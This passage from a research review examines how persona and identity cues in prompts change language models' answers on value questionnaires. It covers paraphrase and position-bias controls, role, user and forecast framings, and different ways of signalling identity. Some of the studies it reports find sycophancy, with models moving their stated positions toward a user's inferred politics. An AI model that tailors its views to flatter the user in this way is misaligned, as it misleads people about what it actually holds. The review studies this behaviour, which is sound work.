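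Matched prompts need a paraphrase control as well as repeated sampling, because rewording a prompt can change the answer as much as changing the identity does. On medical triage questions, Yang and colleagues found that 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model produced larger changes than repeated sampling did, but 12 of those 14 changes were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase of matching length. They also reran scenarios from an earlier audit. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) measured how the log odds of a "yes" to requests such as visas and loans differed from those for a 60-year-old white man. In the rerun on Llama-3.1-70B, the raw effects reached 1.00 log odds, but none of the 14 contrasts clearly exceeded the paraphrase control.

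A null result of this kind does not prove that identity has no effect. Paraphrases can slightly change a prompt's meaning, so an identity effect has to be larger to stand out. The result also depends on whether the researcher compares the size of the changes or their direction. Suppose a gender swap raises the log odds by 0.5 on every item, while paraphrases raise them by 0.5 on half the items and lower them by 0.5 on the other half. The average size is 0.5 in both cases, but the average signed change is 0.5 for gender and zero for paraphrases. A persona effect on a value dimension should have a consistent direction, so the signed average is usually the better test.

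Finally, the uncertainty estimate has to be based on the number of questions rather than the number of prompts. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote 30 questions about each of two traits and worded each question six ways. Kaplan resampled the 30 questions rather than the 180 wordings because answers to different wordings of the same question are similar. A computer draws 30 questions at random with replacement, includes every wording of each, recalculates the average contrast, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages is the 95% confidence interval. If the contrasts for two wordings of one question correlate at 0.5, treating all 180 as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of 1.9. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends grouping related questions and comparing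 models question by question.

This rule is hard to satisfy with value questionnaires because they have few items per value. If an identity cue had no real effect and each of a moral foundation's six items were equally likely to move up or down, all six would still move in the same direction 3% of the time, and at least five would 22% of the time. Repeating the same six items thousands of times cannot make up for having so few.

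### Neutral fillers in whole conversations

Researchers can also match prompts when the identity cue is spread across a conversation. For *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) used GPT-4o to write 50 sets of matched dialogues. In each cued version, each of the user's five turns hints at race, gender or age, such as through a food, a hobby or a piece of slang, but never names the group. The neutral version keeps the same topics for the assistant's turns and replaces the hints with fillers that suggest no identity. Both versions end with a request for five movies. Because both lists follow a conversation, the difference between them excludes the effect of having had one, which a comparison with the movie request alone would include.

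The researchers tested three models from 2024 (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Phi-4) and two from 2025 (Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B). Across nine groups and five models, the recommendations shifted significantly in 31 of 45 cases. A case counted if either of two measures passed an uncorrected 5% test, so chance alone could produce four or five. Every model's recommendations shifted significantly when hints suggested that the user was Black, and also when they suggested that the user was a child, but no model's did when they suggested that the user was white. Either the hints for white users were weak, or the models' neutral recommendations already resembled what they give to white users. If the second explanation is right, a neutral filler does not guarantee a neutral answer.

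Yan and colleagues also controlled the number of hints. When a dialogue combined two hints about race with two about gender, its control kept the race hints and replaced the gender hints with fillers. If the combined dialogue had fewer race hints than its control, a weaker race effect might only reflect that difference. The combined shift was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts, so adding up effects measured one attribute at a time would overestimate their combined effect.

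The fillers cannot distinguish the effect of a user's group from the effect of topics typical of that group. If a user asks about playground games and the model then suggests children's movies, it may have inferred that the user is a child, or it may be responding to the topic of children's games. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Including a question about playground games from a user who is clearly a teacher would help distinguish the two explanations.

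### Gains and the Q² score

Zhou and colleagues' study is the broadest use of the one-attribute design. It covers 57 attributes in 12 categories, from age and country to sleep quality, hobbies and risk tolerance. The researchers expressed these attributes in 287 short statements, such as "You accept moderate risk". They placed each statement before each of 226 items, which asked for an opinion, a choice between two activities or a judgment of someone's behavior, for a total of 64,862 prompts per model.

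Four of the seven pairs of small open models date from 2024 (OLMo-2, Tülu-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1), and three are newer (OLMo-3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5). Zhou and colleagues measured every contrast before and after post-training and described the change with a multiplier called a gain. If an attribute has an effect of x before post-training, a gain of g predicts an effect of g × x afterwards.

An invented example shows how they score the prediction. On one item, changing the religion shifts the log odds by 1.0 before training and 2.0 after it, while changing the gender shifts them by 0.5 before and 0.4 after. The single gain that fits both best is Σxy/Σx², or 2.2/1.25 = 1.76. It predicts effects of 1.76 and 0.88, so it is too low for religion and far too high for gender. The score is

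Q² = 1 − Σ(y − predicted y)² / Σy²

which here is 1 − 0.288/4.16, or 0.93. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting that no attribute has any effect scores 0. Separate gains of 2.0 for religion and 0.8 for gender would score 1 on this item. But extra gains always fit the old items at least as well, so Zhou and colleagues fitted them on 181 items and calculated Q² on 45 new ones.

The first stage of OLMo-3's post-training trains the model to imitate example answers. During this stage, most persona effects grew, but those of gender shrank. The next stage trains the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, and it came closer to increasing all the effects by the same factor. Both stages changed the effects by similar amounts overall. Compared with predicting no change, multiplying all the effects by a single factor reduced the prediction error by only 3% in the first stage, but by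 73% in the second.

On the new items, separate gains scored higher than a single gain by 3.1 points in OLMo-3 and 1.3 points in Qwen2.5, where a point is 0.01 on the Q² scale. In the other five pairs, the difference ranged from −0.02 to 2.1 points and could be due to chance. Even in OLMo-3, separate gains reduced the typical error only from 1.05 to 1.01 log odds. The unevenness in OLMo-3 is real and repeatable, but a single gain accounts for most of the effect of training.

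### Predictable without being portable

A pattern that predicts new items in one model may fail in another model, or in the same model with a different prompt. Zhou and colleagues call such persona effects "predictable without being portable". They used the gains from each of seven pairs of models to predict the effects of training in the other six, for 42 transfers in total. After they adjusted the overall strength to suit the new model, the transferred gains predicted worse than a single gain in 40 transfers, significantly so in 29. Allowing the transferred differences between attributes to shrink removed the significant losses but brought no significant benefit. Estimation error in the transferred gains accounted for only about 8% of the typical shortfall.

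The simpler question of whether persona effects in one finished model predict those in another matters more to most researchers. With a single multiplier to adjust the effects' overall strength, the median Q² was 0.47. The highest was 0.70, from Tülu-3 to Llama-3.1, two versions of the same base model. Using one model's persona effects to predict another's is therefore much better than assuming no effects, but it leaves about half of the squared effect unexplained.

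Rewording the prompt within one model hurt prediction less. The table gives Q² on new items for predicting the effects under a reworded template from the original effects.

| Model | Original effects unchanged | One multiplier | Separate gains refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
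| Qwen3.5 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Tülu-3 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

In Qwen3, rewording mostly changed how strongly the model responded to personas in general, since a single multiplier recovered nearly all of the loss. In OLMo-3, a multiplier did not help because rewording changed which attributes had strong effects. Some of the rewording also changed the task, from answering as the person to selecting the answer for a described respondent. Other changes had less effect. The old gains often stayed useful when only the worked examples changed, and a separate test of 16 attributes found useful transfer between five country settings.

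A correlation between two sets of gains can be misleading when it is calculated around zero, because it is high whenever most gains are large and positive. After a change of both wording and examples, Zhou and colleagues found that the old and new gains correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 by this measure. When they subtracted the average gain from each set, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63.

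A hypothetical example with two attributes shows why. Their gains are 1.1 and 0.9 under the old prompt, and 0.9 and 1.1 under the new one. The correlation around zero is 0.98, even though training amplified the first attribute's effect more under the old prompt and the second's more under the new one. If both attributes had equal effects before training, predicting their effects under the new prompt from the old gains gives about four times the squared error of assuming a gain of 1 for both.

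A ranking of attributes or values by sensitivity that comes from one model and one prompt therefore needs retesting before anyone reuses it. Zhou and colleagues did not rank value dimensions, but the same caution applies to such rankings. Costa and colleagues and Lee and colleagues independently found that Purity varies more across personas than Fairness, using different models, prompts and scoring methods. The estimate that religion affects Tradition far more than Power comes from three older models and one role-play template, so it is a good hypothesis for a current model but has not yet been established for one.

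The new test helps only if it has enough items. In Zhou and colleagues' 12 comparisons, gains newly fitted on eight items per attribute were so noisy that the old gains, adjusted for overall strength, predicted better every time. With 32 items, the new gains predicted better in 11 of the 12. Covering all 287 statements with 32 items each takes 9,184 prompts per model, but a study of one or two attributes would need only a few hundred.

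### Isolated attributes and full personas

An attribute has far more influence when it stands alone in a prompt than when it is part of a detailed description. Zhou and colleagues changed one line in long synthetic profiles. In the models before post-training, the effect was 2% to 10% of its size when the attribute appeared alone. At that rate, the invented contrast of 1.35 between the Catholic and the atheist would shrink to between 0.03 and 0.14, which would move an evenly split answer to 53% at most. The cause could be competition from other attributes, the length of the profile or the position of the line. Effects this small can also be lost in rounding error. For Qwen2.5 before post-training, rounding differences were larger than the effect, and the researchers had to repeat the experiment at higher precision.

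The main contrasts compare values of one attribute with each other and include no neutral sentence, so some of each contrast may come from the model's reaction to particular words. No people tested the statements or items beforehand. The study also does not group the items into value dimensions, so it cannot give a sensitivity score for Fairness or Tradition.

Zhou and colleagues read the forced choices from the probabilities of the first word fragment. A larger model, or one that writes freely or reasons first, might respond differently. When they repeated the test in a chat format, they switched reasoning off in Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on harmful medical advice and found that, with reasoning off, its behavior got steadily worse as the harmful share of the training data grew. With reasoning on, it stayed close to normal until that share reached 90%. Kaplan did not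 test personas, but the result is a good reason to measure persona contrasts in both settings.

All 287 statements also name the attribute outright. A first name or dialect can signal the same group, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that the choice of signal can change the conclusion.

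## Role, user or forecast: how the identity is signalled

A prompt can introduce the same identity in three ways. It can tell the model to play a person, tell the model that the user is that person, or ask the model to predict that person's answer. Studies often call all three "persona prompting", but they ask for different things, as the chastity item shows:

| Framing | Prompt | Whose view it asks for |
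|---|---|---|
| Role | "You are a widow of 74 who goes to Mass every morning. How far do you agree?" | The widow's |
| User | "I am a widow of 74 who goes to Mass every morning. How far do you agree?" | The model's |
| Forecast | "How far would a widow of 74 who goes to Mass every morning agree?" | The widow's |

In the role and forecast framings, the right answer is the widow's view, so an ideal model that rated the item 2 at baseline would move to about 5 in both. In the user framing, the question is still about the model's own rating. Learning who is asking gives the model no new reason to value chastity, so an ideal model would answer 2 to every user. A factual question, by contrast, has the same right answer in all three framings. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, give the example of whether a 20-year-old American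 woman is old enough to drive.

A model can still have good reasons to take the user into account. Advice on planning a wedding should reflect the couple's religion, even if the model's rating of chastity should not. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, let context and user history override some defaults without an explicit request (OpenAI, 2025). Its example was about style, with a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly allowing swearing. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) found that neither OpenAI's December 2025 specification nor Anthropic's November 2025 post on political even-handedness states how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. A researcher who counts changes under the user framing as a fault therefore has to state and defend that standard.

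### Country cues in the World Values Survey

Wedgwood and colleagues tested all three framings on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a study of people's beliefs in many countries. They used 13 pairs of a country and an interview language, such as Egypt with Arabic or Canada with French. A language-only prompt put the question in that language and named no country. The other three prompts each added one sentence, which in English was "I am from Egypt", "Answer as if you are from Egypt" or "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?"

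Two scores summarize the results. Both use the model's answer to the plain English question as the baseline:

shift magnitude = d(answer, baseline)

directional alignment = d(baseline, people) − d(answer, people)

"People" means the answers of those surveyed in that language and country. For ordered options, d is the average number of steps between two answers, divided by the length of the scale. Suppose a question about the importance of religion has four options, which 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of people in a country choose, in that order. If the model's baseline answer is the third option, its distance from the people is (2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1)/3, or 0.50. If a country cue moves it to the first option, the distance falls to 0.23, the shift is 2/3, or 0.67, and the alignment is 0.27. If the cue instead moves it to the fourth option, the shift is 0.33 and the alignment is −0.27. A large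 shift can therefore move the model's answers away from those of the people it is supposed to represent.

The table gives the shift for each prompt, with the alignment in brackets.

| Model | Language only | User | Role | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 (−0.005) | 0.166 (0.007) | 0.193 (0.031) | 0.261 (0.073) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 (−0.010) | 0.150 (0.018) | 0.192 (0.019) | 0.209 (0.019) |
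| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 (0.012) | 0.168 (0.038) | 0.216 (0.059) | 0.238 (0.075) |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 (−0.034) | 0.169 (−0.007) | 0.216 (0.020) | 0.255 (0.034) |

In all four models, the user framing produces the smallest shift of the three country cues and the forecast produces the largest. An ideal model would show roughly this order, except that the user framing should add nothing. It is hard to tell how much the user framing does add, because in ten of the 13 slices the user prompt also changes the language from English. For GPT-5.4, the user prompt gives a shift of 0.166, but the language-only prompt already gives 0.137. Comparing "I am from Egypt" in Arabic with the plain question in Arabic would isolate the cue's effect.

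Chance also contributes, because Wedgwood and colleagues collected only one answer per cell. If a model picked between two neighboring options with equal probability on four-point questions, its answers would shift by 0.17 on average even without a cue. GPT-5.4's answers probably vary much less than that, and chance can't easily explain why the same order appears in four models. But the size of the user effect remains uncertain because each question was asked only once per condition.

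Every prompt, including the forecasts, ended by telling the model to choose the option closest to "your view" if it was unsure. That instruction contradicts a request to predict someone else's answer, so the study may understate how far forecasts differ from the other framings. Gemini also answered only 79% of the questions in the forecast condition, largely because it refused many in Arabic, so its scores there cover fewer questions.

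The forecast prompt improved alignment most on religiosity, where it brought GPT-5.4 closer to the human average by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen by 0.36 and Gemini by 0.27. Alignment on gender roles and attitudes to work also improved in several models, but alignment on institutional trust and support for democracy improved little or got worse. GPT-5.4 predicted far too much trust in institutions for India and did not predict the high trust that people in China report. Great Britain, Canada and the United States were also difficult. Qwen's answers for these three countries moved, on average, further from those of the people surveyed.

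GPT-5.4's forecasts of institutional trust matched people's answers poorly, but they still differed between countries, with India far above the world average. Poor alignment therefore doesn't mean that a model's answers stay the same across identities. A test of sensitivity should measure how much the answers change, and leave alignment to studies of how well models imitate people.

### When the identity belongs to the user

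In some models, a fact about the user changes answers as much as an assigned role does. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave three models German survey questions about emotional reactions to environmental problems and beliefs about them, scoring each of the two dimensions from 0 to 10. They introduced six professional identities, such as a chief financial officer and an environmental advocate, once as the model's role ("You are") and once as the user's identity ("I am"). The figures are average straight-line distances from the baseline on the two scores.

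| Model | Role ("You are") | User ("I am") |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |

Claude moved further for a user than when playing the same person. GPT-5.2 came closest to the ideal pattern, but its 0.74 is still well above zero. Kunkel and colleagues report that GPT-5.2's average position across the identities differed by only 0.10 points between the two framings, and conclude that the framing matters least for this model. However, that average does not measure the size of the shifts. The financial officer and the advocate move the answers in opposite directions, so the average can stay in place while each identity moves them nearly twice as far in one framing as in the other.

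A model playing a role is still influenced by the user. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, had models comment on invented news items. Three models, two of them also among those tested, scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right). When the prompt described the user's political group but gave no opinion, all 13 models moved toward the side they associated with that group. In five of the models, the researchers also assigned a political role. The role explained between 11% and 25% of the variance in the scores, but at most 1.3% of the variance in how far the user's identity or opinion moved them. A model playing a conservative starts further to the right, but a left-wing user still moves it about as far left as they would without the role. A test that only assigns roles would miss this influence.

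Fu and colleagues also found that models more sensitive to a user's identity tended to be less sensitive to the user's opinion, with a correlation of −0.76 across the 13 models. Kimi-K2.5's answers shifted the most in response to a group description, but shifted away from a stated opinion. Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 model, shifted little in response to the description and the most in response to the opinion. However, the identity cues were unusually strong, because each description included the group's politics. The model was also told that it was writing an analysis for this user, which it could reasonably take as a request to tailor the answer.

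Timoneda used a more natural signal, with scripted users who revealed their politics over seven turns of conversation, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), GPT-5.5 averaged 8.40 with strongly liberal users and 4.82 with strongly conservative ones. Claude Opus 4.8 varied mainly in whether it answered. It took a position in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and refused 97% of the time with everyone else. Scoring every refusal as a neutral 5 would make Claude look almost unaffected by the user's politics.

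Timoneda tested six systems, and five of them gave firm answers on climate change and Nazism to every user. All six moved toward the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so a failure to detect who was asking does not explain the firm answers. Whether a model's answers stay steady across users therefore depends on the topic, and a result on one value dimension is weak evidence about another.

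### Labels, names, dialect and earlier conversations

After choosing a framing, the researcher has to choose how to signal the identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* compares four signals of a user's race, three of which can also convey gender. The first is an explicit label, such as a statement that the user is a Black male. The second is a name such as Tyrone, which only suggests the identity. The third is dialect, for which the researchers rewrote the request in African American English. The fourth is an earlier conversation by a real person from the group, placed before the question.

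The 14.8 million prompts asked whether a symptom needs a doctor, what salary to request, or whether an employer is breaking the law, so the study measured advice rather than values. The researchers chose questions whose answers should not depend on race or gender. They tested GPT-5.2 and two small models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. For every prompt they measured how much a signal changed the answer compared with no signal, then correlated these changes across prompts.

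| Comparison, for race | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Black and white users, same signal | 0.98 |
| Same group, different signals | 0.66 |
| Same group, name and label | 0.84 |
| Same group, earlier conversation and another signal | 0.70 |
| Same group, dialect and another signal | 0.49 |

Answers differed less between groups signalled in the same way than between different ways of signalling the same group. Adding any name to a prompt changes the answers, and the change is almost the same for Tyrone as for a typically white name.

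These correlations would not reveal a constant gap between the groups, such as salaries that were always $1,000 lower for Black users. Because all the changes are measured against the same no-signal answers, noise in those answers raises every correlation. If no signal had any effect and the noise were equal in all conditions, the changes would still correlate at 0.5. The signals therefore probably agree less than the 0.66 correlation suggests.

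The gap between groups is a more direct measure, and it was unstable too. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three topics, at least two signals produced clearly opposite results for which race the model favored, and the same was true of gender. A study using only one signal would have found a different direction from the majority of signals in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

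Models often fail to infer the user's identity from the signal. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from a label, 9% to 36% of the time from a name, depending on the list of names, and 10% of the time from dialect. From an earlier conversation, all three models identified them less than 2% of the time. A signal can still change a model's answers when the model doesn't recognize the identity. OLMo-2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, but it responded to the wording itself, and dialect produced larger racial gaps in its answers than in those of the other two models.

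In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six kinds of signal across seven models, most of them from 2024. When they compared groups directly, the choice of signal mattered a great deal. Out of 24 combinations of task and attribute, a name in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) produced a significant difference in one, an earlier human conversation in nine, and an explicit label in the user's message in 20. A researcher who used only names would have concluded that these models hardly respond to identity. Answers under the six kinds of signal did correlate at 0.91 to 0.96, but this doesn't contradict the result, because the researchers correlated the answers themselves rather than the changes from a baseline. Questions differ so much that answers will correlate highly under almost any signal.

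How the identity is signalled also matters when the model is assigned a role. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) crossed three ways of assigning a role ("You are a Hispanic woman", "Think of a Hispanic woman" or a short interview in which the person states the attributes) with three ways of describing the group (a surname and title, a plain label, or a label with its category, as on a form). They tested five open models from 2024 and early 2025. Surnames and interviews made the models' self-descriptions less stereotyped. The difference was most striking in OLMo-2-32B, which wrote 99% of its self-descriptions as a Hispanic person in a language other than English after "Think of" and a plain label, but none after a surname or an interview.

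The benefit did not carry over fully to survey questions. In OLMo-2-7B, the model closest to human answers, the average distance from those answers was 0.12 for interviews with either kind of label and 0.14 for every other combination, including interviews with surnames. Lutz and colleagues did not vary the order of the answer options, which could affect a difference this small. A signal that improves free text may therefore not improve answers to a value questionnaire, so it needs testing on the questionnaire itself.

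### One national difference in two languages

The measured effect of an identity also depends on how much else the description contains and on the language of the items. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, tested both with JEV, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV returns a probability for each answer option and never writes text. They gave it 24 items that score six dimensions of national culture, such as individualism and power distance (acceptance of hierarchy). Each of the twelve Saudi personas had an American counterpart, matched on age and gender when the description stated them.

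Their main measure compares the model's Saudi–American difference with the difference between the two countries' published scores. If d is the list of the model's six differences and h the list of published ones, then

share = Σ d × h / Σ h²

A share of 100% means the model moved the full published distance in the published direction. In English, the numerator sums to 7,751 and the denominator to 8,897, which gives 87%. Individualism alone contributes 55 of those 87 points, so the share mostly reflects one dimension. The share can also be high despite errors on other dimensions. For example, the model's Saudi personas scored 33 points below its American ones on long-term orientation, although the published Saudi score is 10 points higher.

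| Persona description | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 96% | 81% |
| Country and gender or age | 88% | 64% |
| Country, gender and age | 85% | 57% |
| All 12 pairs | 87% | 62% |

Each added attribute weakened the effect of nationality. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern on a larger scale when they put a single attribute into a long profile. The first row is based on only one pair per language. Still, a study that described respondents in detail would report a smaller national difference than one that named only the country, even if both used the same model.

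To find out why the Arabic difference was smaller, Asseri and Asseri varied the languages of the persona description and the items separately, using a prompt that told the model to imagine being the person. With English items, the share was 104% when the persona description was in English and 97% when it was in Arabic. With Arabic items, it was 72% and 70%. The smaller difference therefore came almost entirely from the Arabic items. For example, the Saudi personas agreed more than the American ones that an organization's rules should never be broken, by half a point in English but by almost nothing in Arabic. There was only one Arabic translation, so its wording could be responsible rather than the language.

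Without a persona, JEV gave answers that were closer to the American personas' than to the Saudi personas' but resembled neither, so calling this default "American" would be misleading. On a line from the average American persona (0) to the average Saudi persona (1), the nearest point to the default was at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. But in English the default was 61 points away from that line, which is only 100 points long.

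Changing the framing moved this default even when the prompt described nobody. With Arabic items, the default was 0.02 under the usual role-style instructions, but 0.53, about halfway between the nationalities, when the prompt asked which answer an undescribed respondent would choose. The gap between Saudi and American answers was also smaller under the forecast framing than under the role framing, at 100 points versus 117 in English and 56 versus 92 in Arabic.

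Wedgwood and colleagues found the largest shifts with forecasts, but the two results are compatible. They measured shift as the distance from the model's own baseline, so it also includes the general effect of answering as a person instead of an AI. Asking for a forecast for "someone", without stating a country, would separate that effect from the effect of nationality.

### What a claim of invariance has to specify

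A value dimension can stay the same under one framing and change under another, so a report that calls it persona-invariant has to name the framing. It also has to give the exact cue, its place in the prompt, the language of both the cue and the items, and anything else the description contained. The baseline should differ from the tested prompts only in the identity. The report should give results for each signal separately, because an average over a name and a label could hide a large effect of the label.

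The report also needs evidence that the model registered the identity. If a model doesn't recognize a user's group from an earlier conversation, unchanged answers don't show how it would treat a user whose group it did recognize. Timoneda checked this by having the scripted users ask each system to place them on a political scale, and the pizza question showed that the systems could adapt when there was no reason for caution. The report also has to give refusals as a separate result for each identity.

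A claim that met these conditions might read: "In December 2026, this model's average Fairness rating stayed within 0.3 points of its no-persona baseline when English-speaking users were Catholic, Muslim or not religious, whether they stated this outright or mentioned it in earlier conversation. The model identified the religion in at least 95% of cases and refused equally rarely for all three groups." The claim would cover users in those three groups, but would not predict what the model does when told to play a member of one.

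## Controls for wording, option order and answer format

Language models often favor an answer because of its place in the list or the letter next to it. This bias can hide the effect of a persona. Suppose a model's log odds of choosing "agree" over "disagree" are 0 under one persona and 1 under another, so the chance of agreement rises from 50% to 73%. If the prompt lists "agree" first and position bias adds 3 to the log odds of whichever option comes first, the log odds become 3 and 4, and the chance of agreement rises only from 95% to 98%. The persona still shifts the log odds by 1, but the measured change in agreement falls from 23 percentage points to 3.

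If a model's true log odds of agreeing are 0 under the first persona and 1 under the second, a bias that adds 3 to both gives 3 and 4. The difference in log odds is still 1, but the difference in percentages changes. A bias that depends on the persona distorts both differences. For example, a bias of 3 under the first persona and 1 under the second gives log odds of 3 and 2, so the second persona appears to agree less when it actually agrees more.

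The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means presenting the options in every order equally often. The table shows counterbalancing with unequal biases, assuming each bias favors whichever option comes first.

| Order | First persona | Second persona | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Agree" first | 3 (95%) | 2 (88%) | −1 |
| "Agree" second | −3 (5%) | 0 (50%) | +3 |
| Average | 0 (50%) | 1 (69%) | +1 |

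The average log odds recover the true difference of 1. The average percentages, in brackets, are closer to the true 73% than those from either order alone, but still below it. When the bias is 3 under both personas, the average percentages are less accurate, at 50% and 55%. Counterbalancing stops a position bias from favoring one answer, but a strong bias still limits how much the persona can change the percentages.

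At a temperature of zero, the effect can disappear. With a bias of 3 under both personas, the model would always pick the first option, so each persona would agree in exactly half of the counterbalanced prompts. Only the underlying probabilities would show a difference, and many companies no longer reveal them.

Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, found similarly one-sided answers in Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025. Its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 for 17 of 18 pairs of yes-or-no questions when it answered directly, and for 7 of 8 pairs when the prompt cast it as a survey respondent. Swapping the labels that stood for yes and no changed several of the study's results. A log-odds contrast from such a model may therefore reflect the labels as much as the persona.

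Persona prompts can make a model's answers less varied. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) sampled 500 answers to each of 193 World Values Survey questions from Phi-3-mini, a 2024 model. For all ten demographic groups, the answers varied less with a persona prompt than without one, partly because they were more often concentrated on a single option.

Part of the bias comes from the option labels rather than their positions. Didenko and colleagues review an experiment in which Zheng and colleagues gave exam questions to models from 2023. Although the sample was balanced, LLaMA-30B picked A 35% of the time and D only 16%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favored C. Removing the letters cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's imbalance by about four fifths. Printing a rating scale from 5 down to 0 therefore may not be enough. If 5 still means "strongly agree", a preference for the digit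 5 will still skew the answers toward agreement. To cancel this effect, a researcher also has to run a version in which 5 means "strongly disagree".

### The order check on the moral foundations

Lee and colleagues worried that a fixed order of answer options might have produced the consistency they found in the moral foundations. To check, they repeated the questionnaire with 60 personas and shuffled the order of the items. These are the scores for each foundation after centering:

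| Value dimension | Original order | Shuffled order | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | +0.60 | +0.14 | −0.46 |
| Fairness | −0.29 | +0.04 | +0.32 |
| Ingroup | −0.05 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| Authority | −0.54 | −0.08 | +0.46 |
| Purity | +0.28 | +0.25 | −0.03 |

Shuffling the questions does not test whether the order of the answer options affects the model's choices. The options in the study's sample prompts run from A ("Not at all relevant") to F ("Extremely relevant"), and a model biased toward later letters would be just as biased after the shuffle. Each sample prompt also contains only one question, so if the check used the same kind of prompt, shuffling could not have changed the text of any prompt.

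Harm moved about three quarters of the way to zero, and Authority moved 85% of the way. Fairness changed sign, and Ingroup fell from third place to last. Lee and colleagues still call the pattern stable because Harm stayed positive and Authority stayed negative.

They also report a correlation of 0.77 between the two conditions, without saying which numbers they correlated. The five pairs of scores in the table correlate at 0.49, or at 0.60 by rank, so the 0.77 must come from other numbers. It plausibly comes from the average answers to individual items, since Lee and colleagues mention fluctuations at that level. Such a correlation could be high even if the foundations' scores change, because some items get higher ratings than others in any order. The correlation of 0.49 is weak evidence that the foundations' scores are stable, since five unrelated pairs of numbers would correlate at least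 that strongly, in either direction, about 40% of the time.

The changes are probably too large to be due to chance. In the main experiment, switching between sets of 200 personas never moved a model's score on a foundation by more than 0.15. With 60 personas, this noise would be about 1.8 times as large, or up to 0.26, and four of the five changes exceed that. Either the shuffle did alter the prompts, for example because the check put several questions into one conversation, or something else differed between the two runs.

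The column for the original order is also puzzling, because Fairness is negative and Purity is positive, while all seven models in the main experiment had the opposite signs. Lee and colleagues do not name the model they used for the check.

The check therefore does not rule out position bias in the main results. A preference for certain letters would apply to every foundation, so it cannot easily explain on its own why Fairness had a higher inertia score than Purity, but it could have raised the scores of all five. A direct test would be to give the same personas the same items with the options reversed, from F to A.

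### Question order, paraphrases and unbalanced options

Question order affects people as well. Kang describes a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when the question about him came first, compared with 57% when it followed a question about Al Gore. The respondents remembered the earlier question, whereas a model can show this kind of effect only if the earlier question is still in its prompt.

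In the PERSIST experiment, reported in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models from 2024 and 2025, with up to 685 billion parameters. They used 250 question orders and 100 paraphrases. Shuffling the questions made answers vary only when the conversation history stayed in the prompt. Keeping the history made models with fewer than 50 billion parameters much less consistent, but made the four larger ones more consistent.

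Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. The temperature was zero, so random sampling was not the main cause. Larger models' answers varied less, but they were also more extreme, which leaves less room to vary.

Paraphrasing added to the variation from shuffling in the four largest models but made no significant difference in the 19 smaller ones. Large models may answer consistently under one wording and still change their answers under another, so repeating a single prompt is a poor test of their consistency.

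PERSIST also found that the amount of variation depends on the persona. Answers varied less when a model played a Buddhist monk than when it answered as an ordinary assistant, and more when it played a person with schizophrenia. Researchers therefore have to estimate the variation for each persona instead of assuming it matches the no-persona baseline. In a separate test at a temperature of 0.6, letting models reason first generally made answers more variable in GPT-OSS, Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models.

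A questionnaire can introduce a position bias if it usually puts the same kind of answer in the same place. Didenko and colleagues ranked 20 models with a test called GYROval. An automatic wording check could classify 141 of its items but not another 84. In 129 of the 141 (91.5%), the answer that counts toward a secular or emancipative score comes second. The second option is also slightly longer on average (73 characters versus 68) and contains more hedging words.

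The main run never reversed the order of the options. If position alone made a model choose the second option 10 percentage points more often, its score would rise by 10 × (0.915 − 0.085), or about 8 points. By comparison, switching to Russian changed the average score by 3 or 4 points. Position bias could help keep the models in the same order across roles, but it would explain a change in a model's score between roles only if the bias changed too.

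Didenko and colleagues say that a pilot study with both orders found no substantial effect, but its records omit the models, the number of items and the effect sizes, so the smallest bias it could have detected is unknown. They plan to rerun some of the models with both orders.

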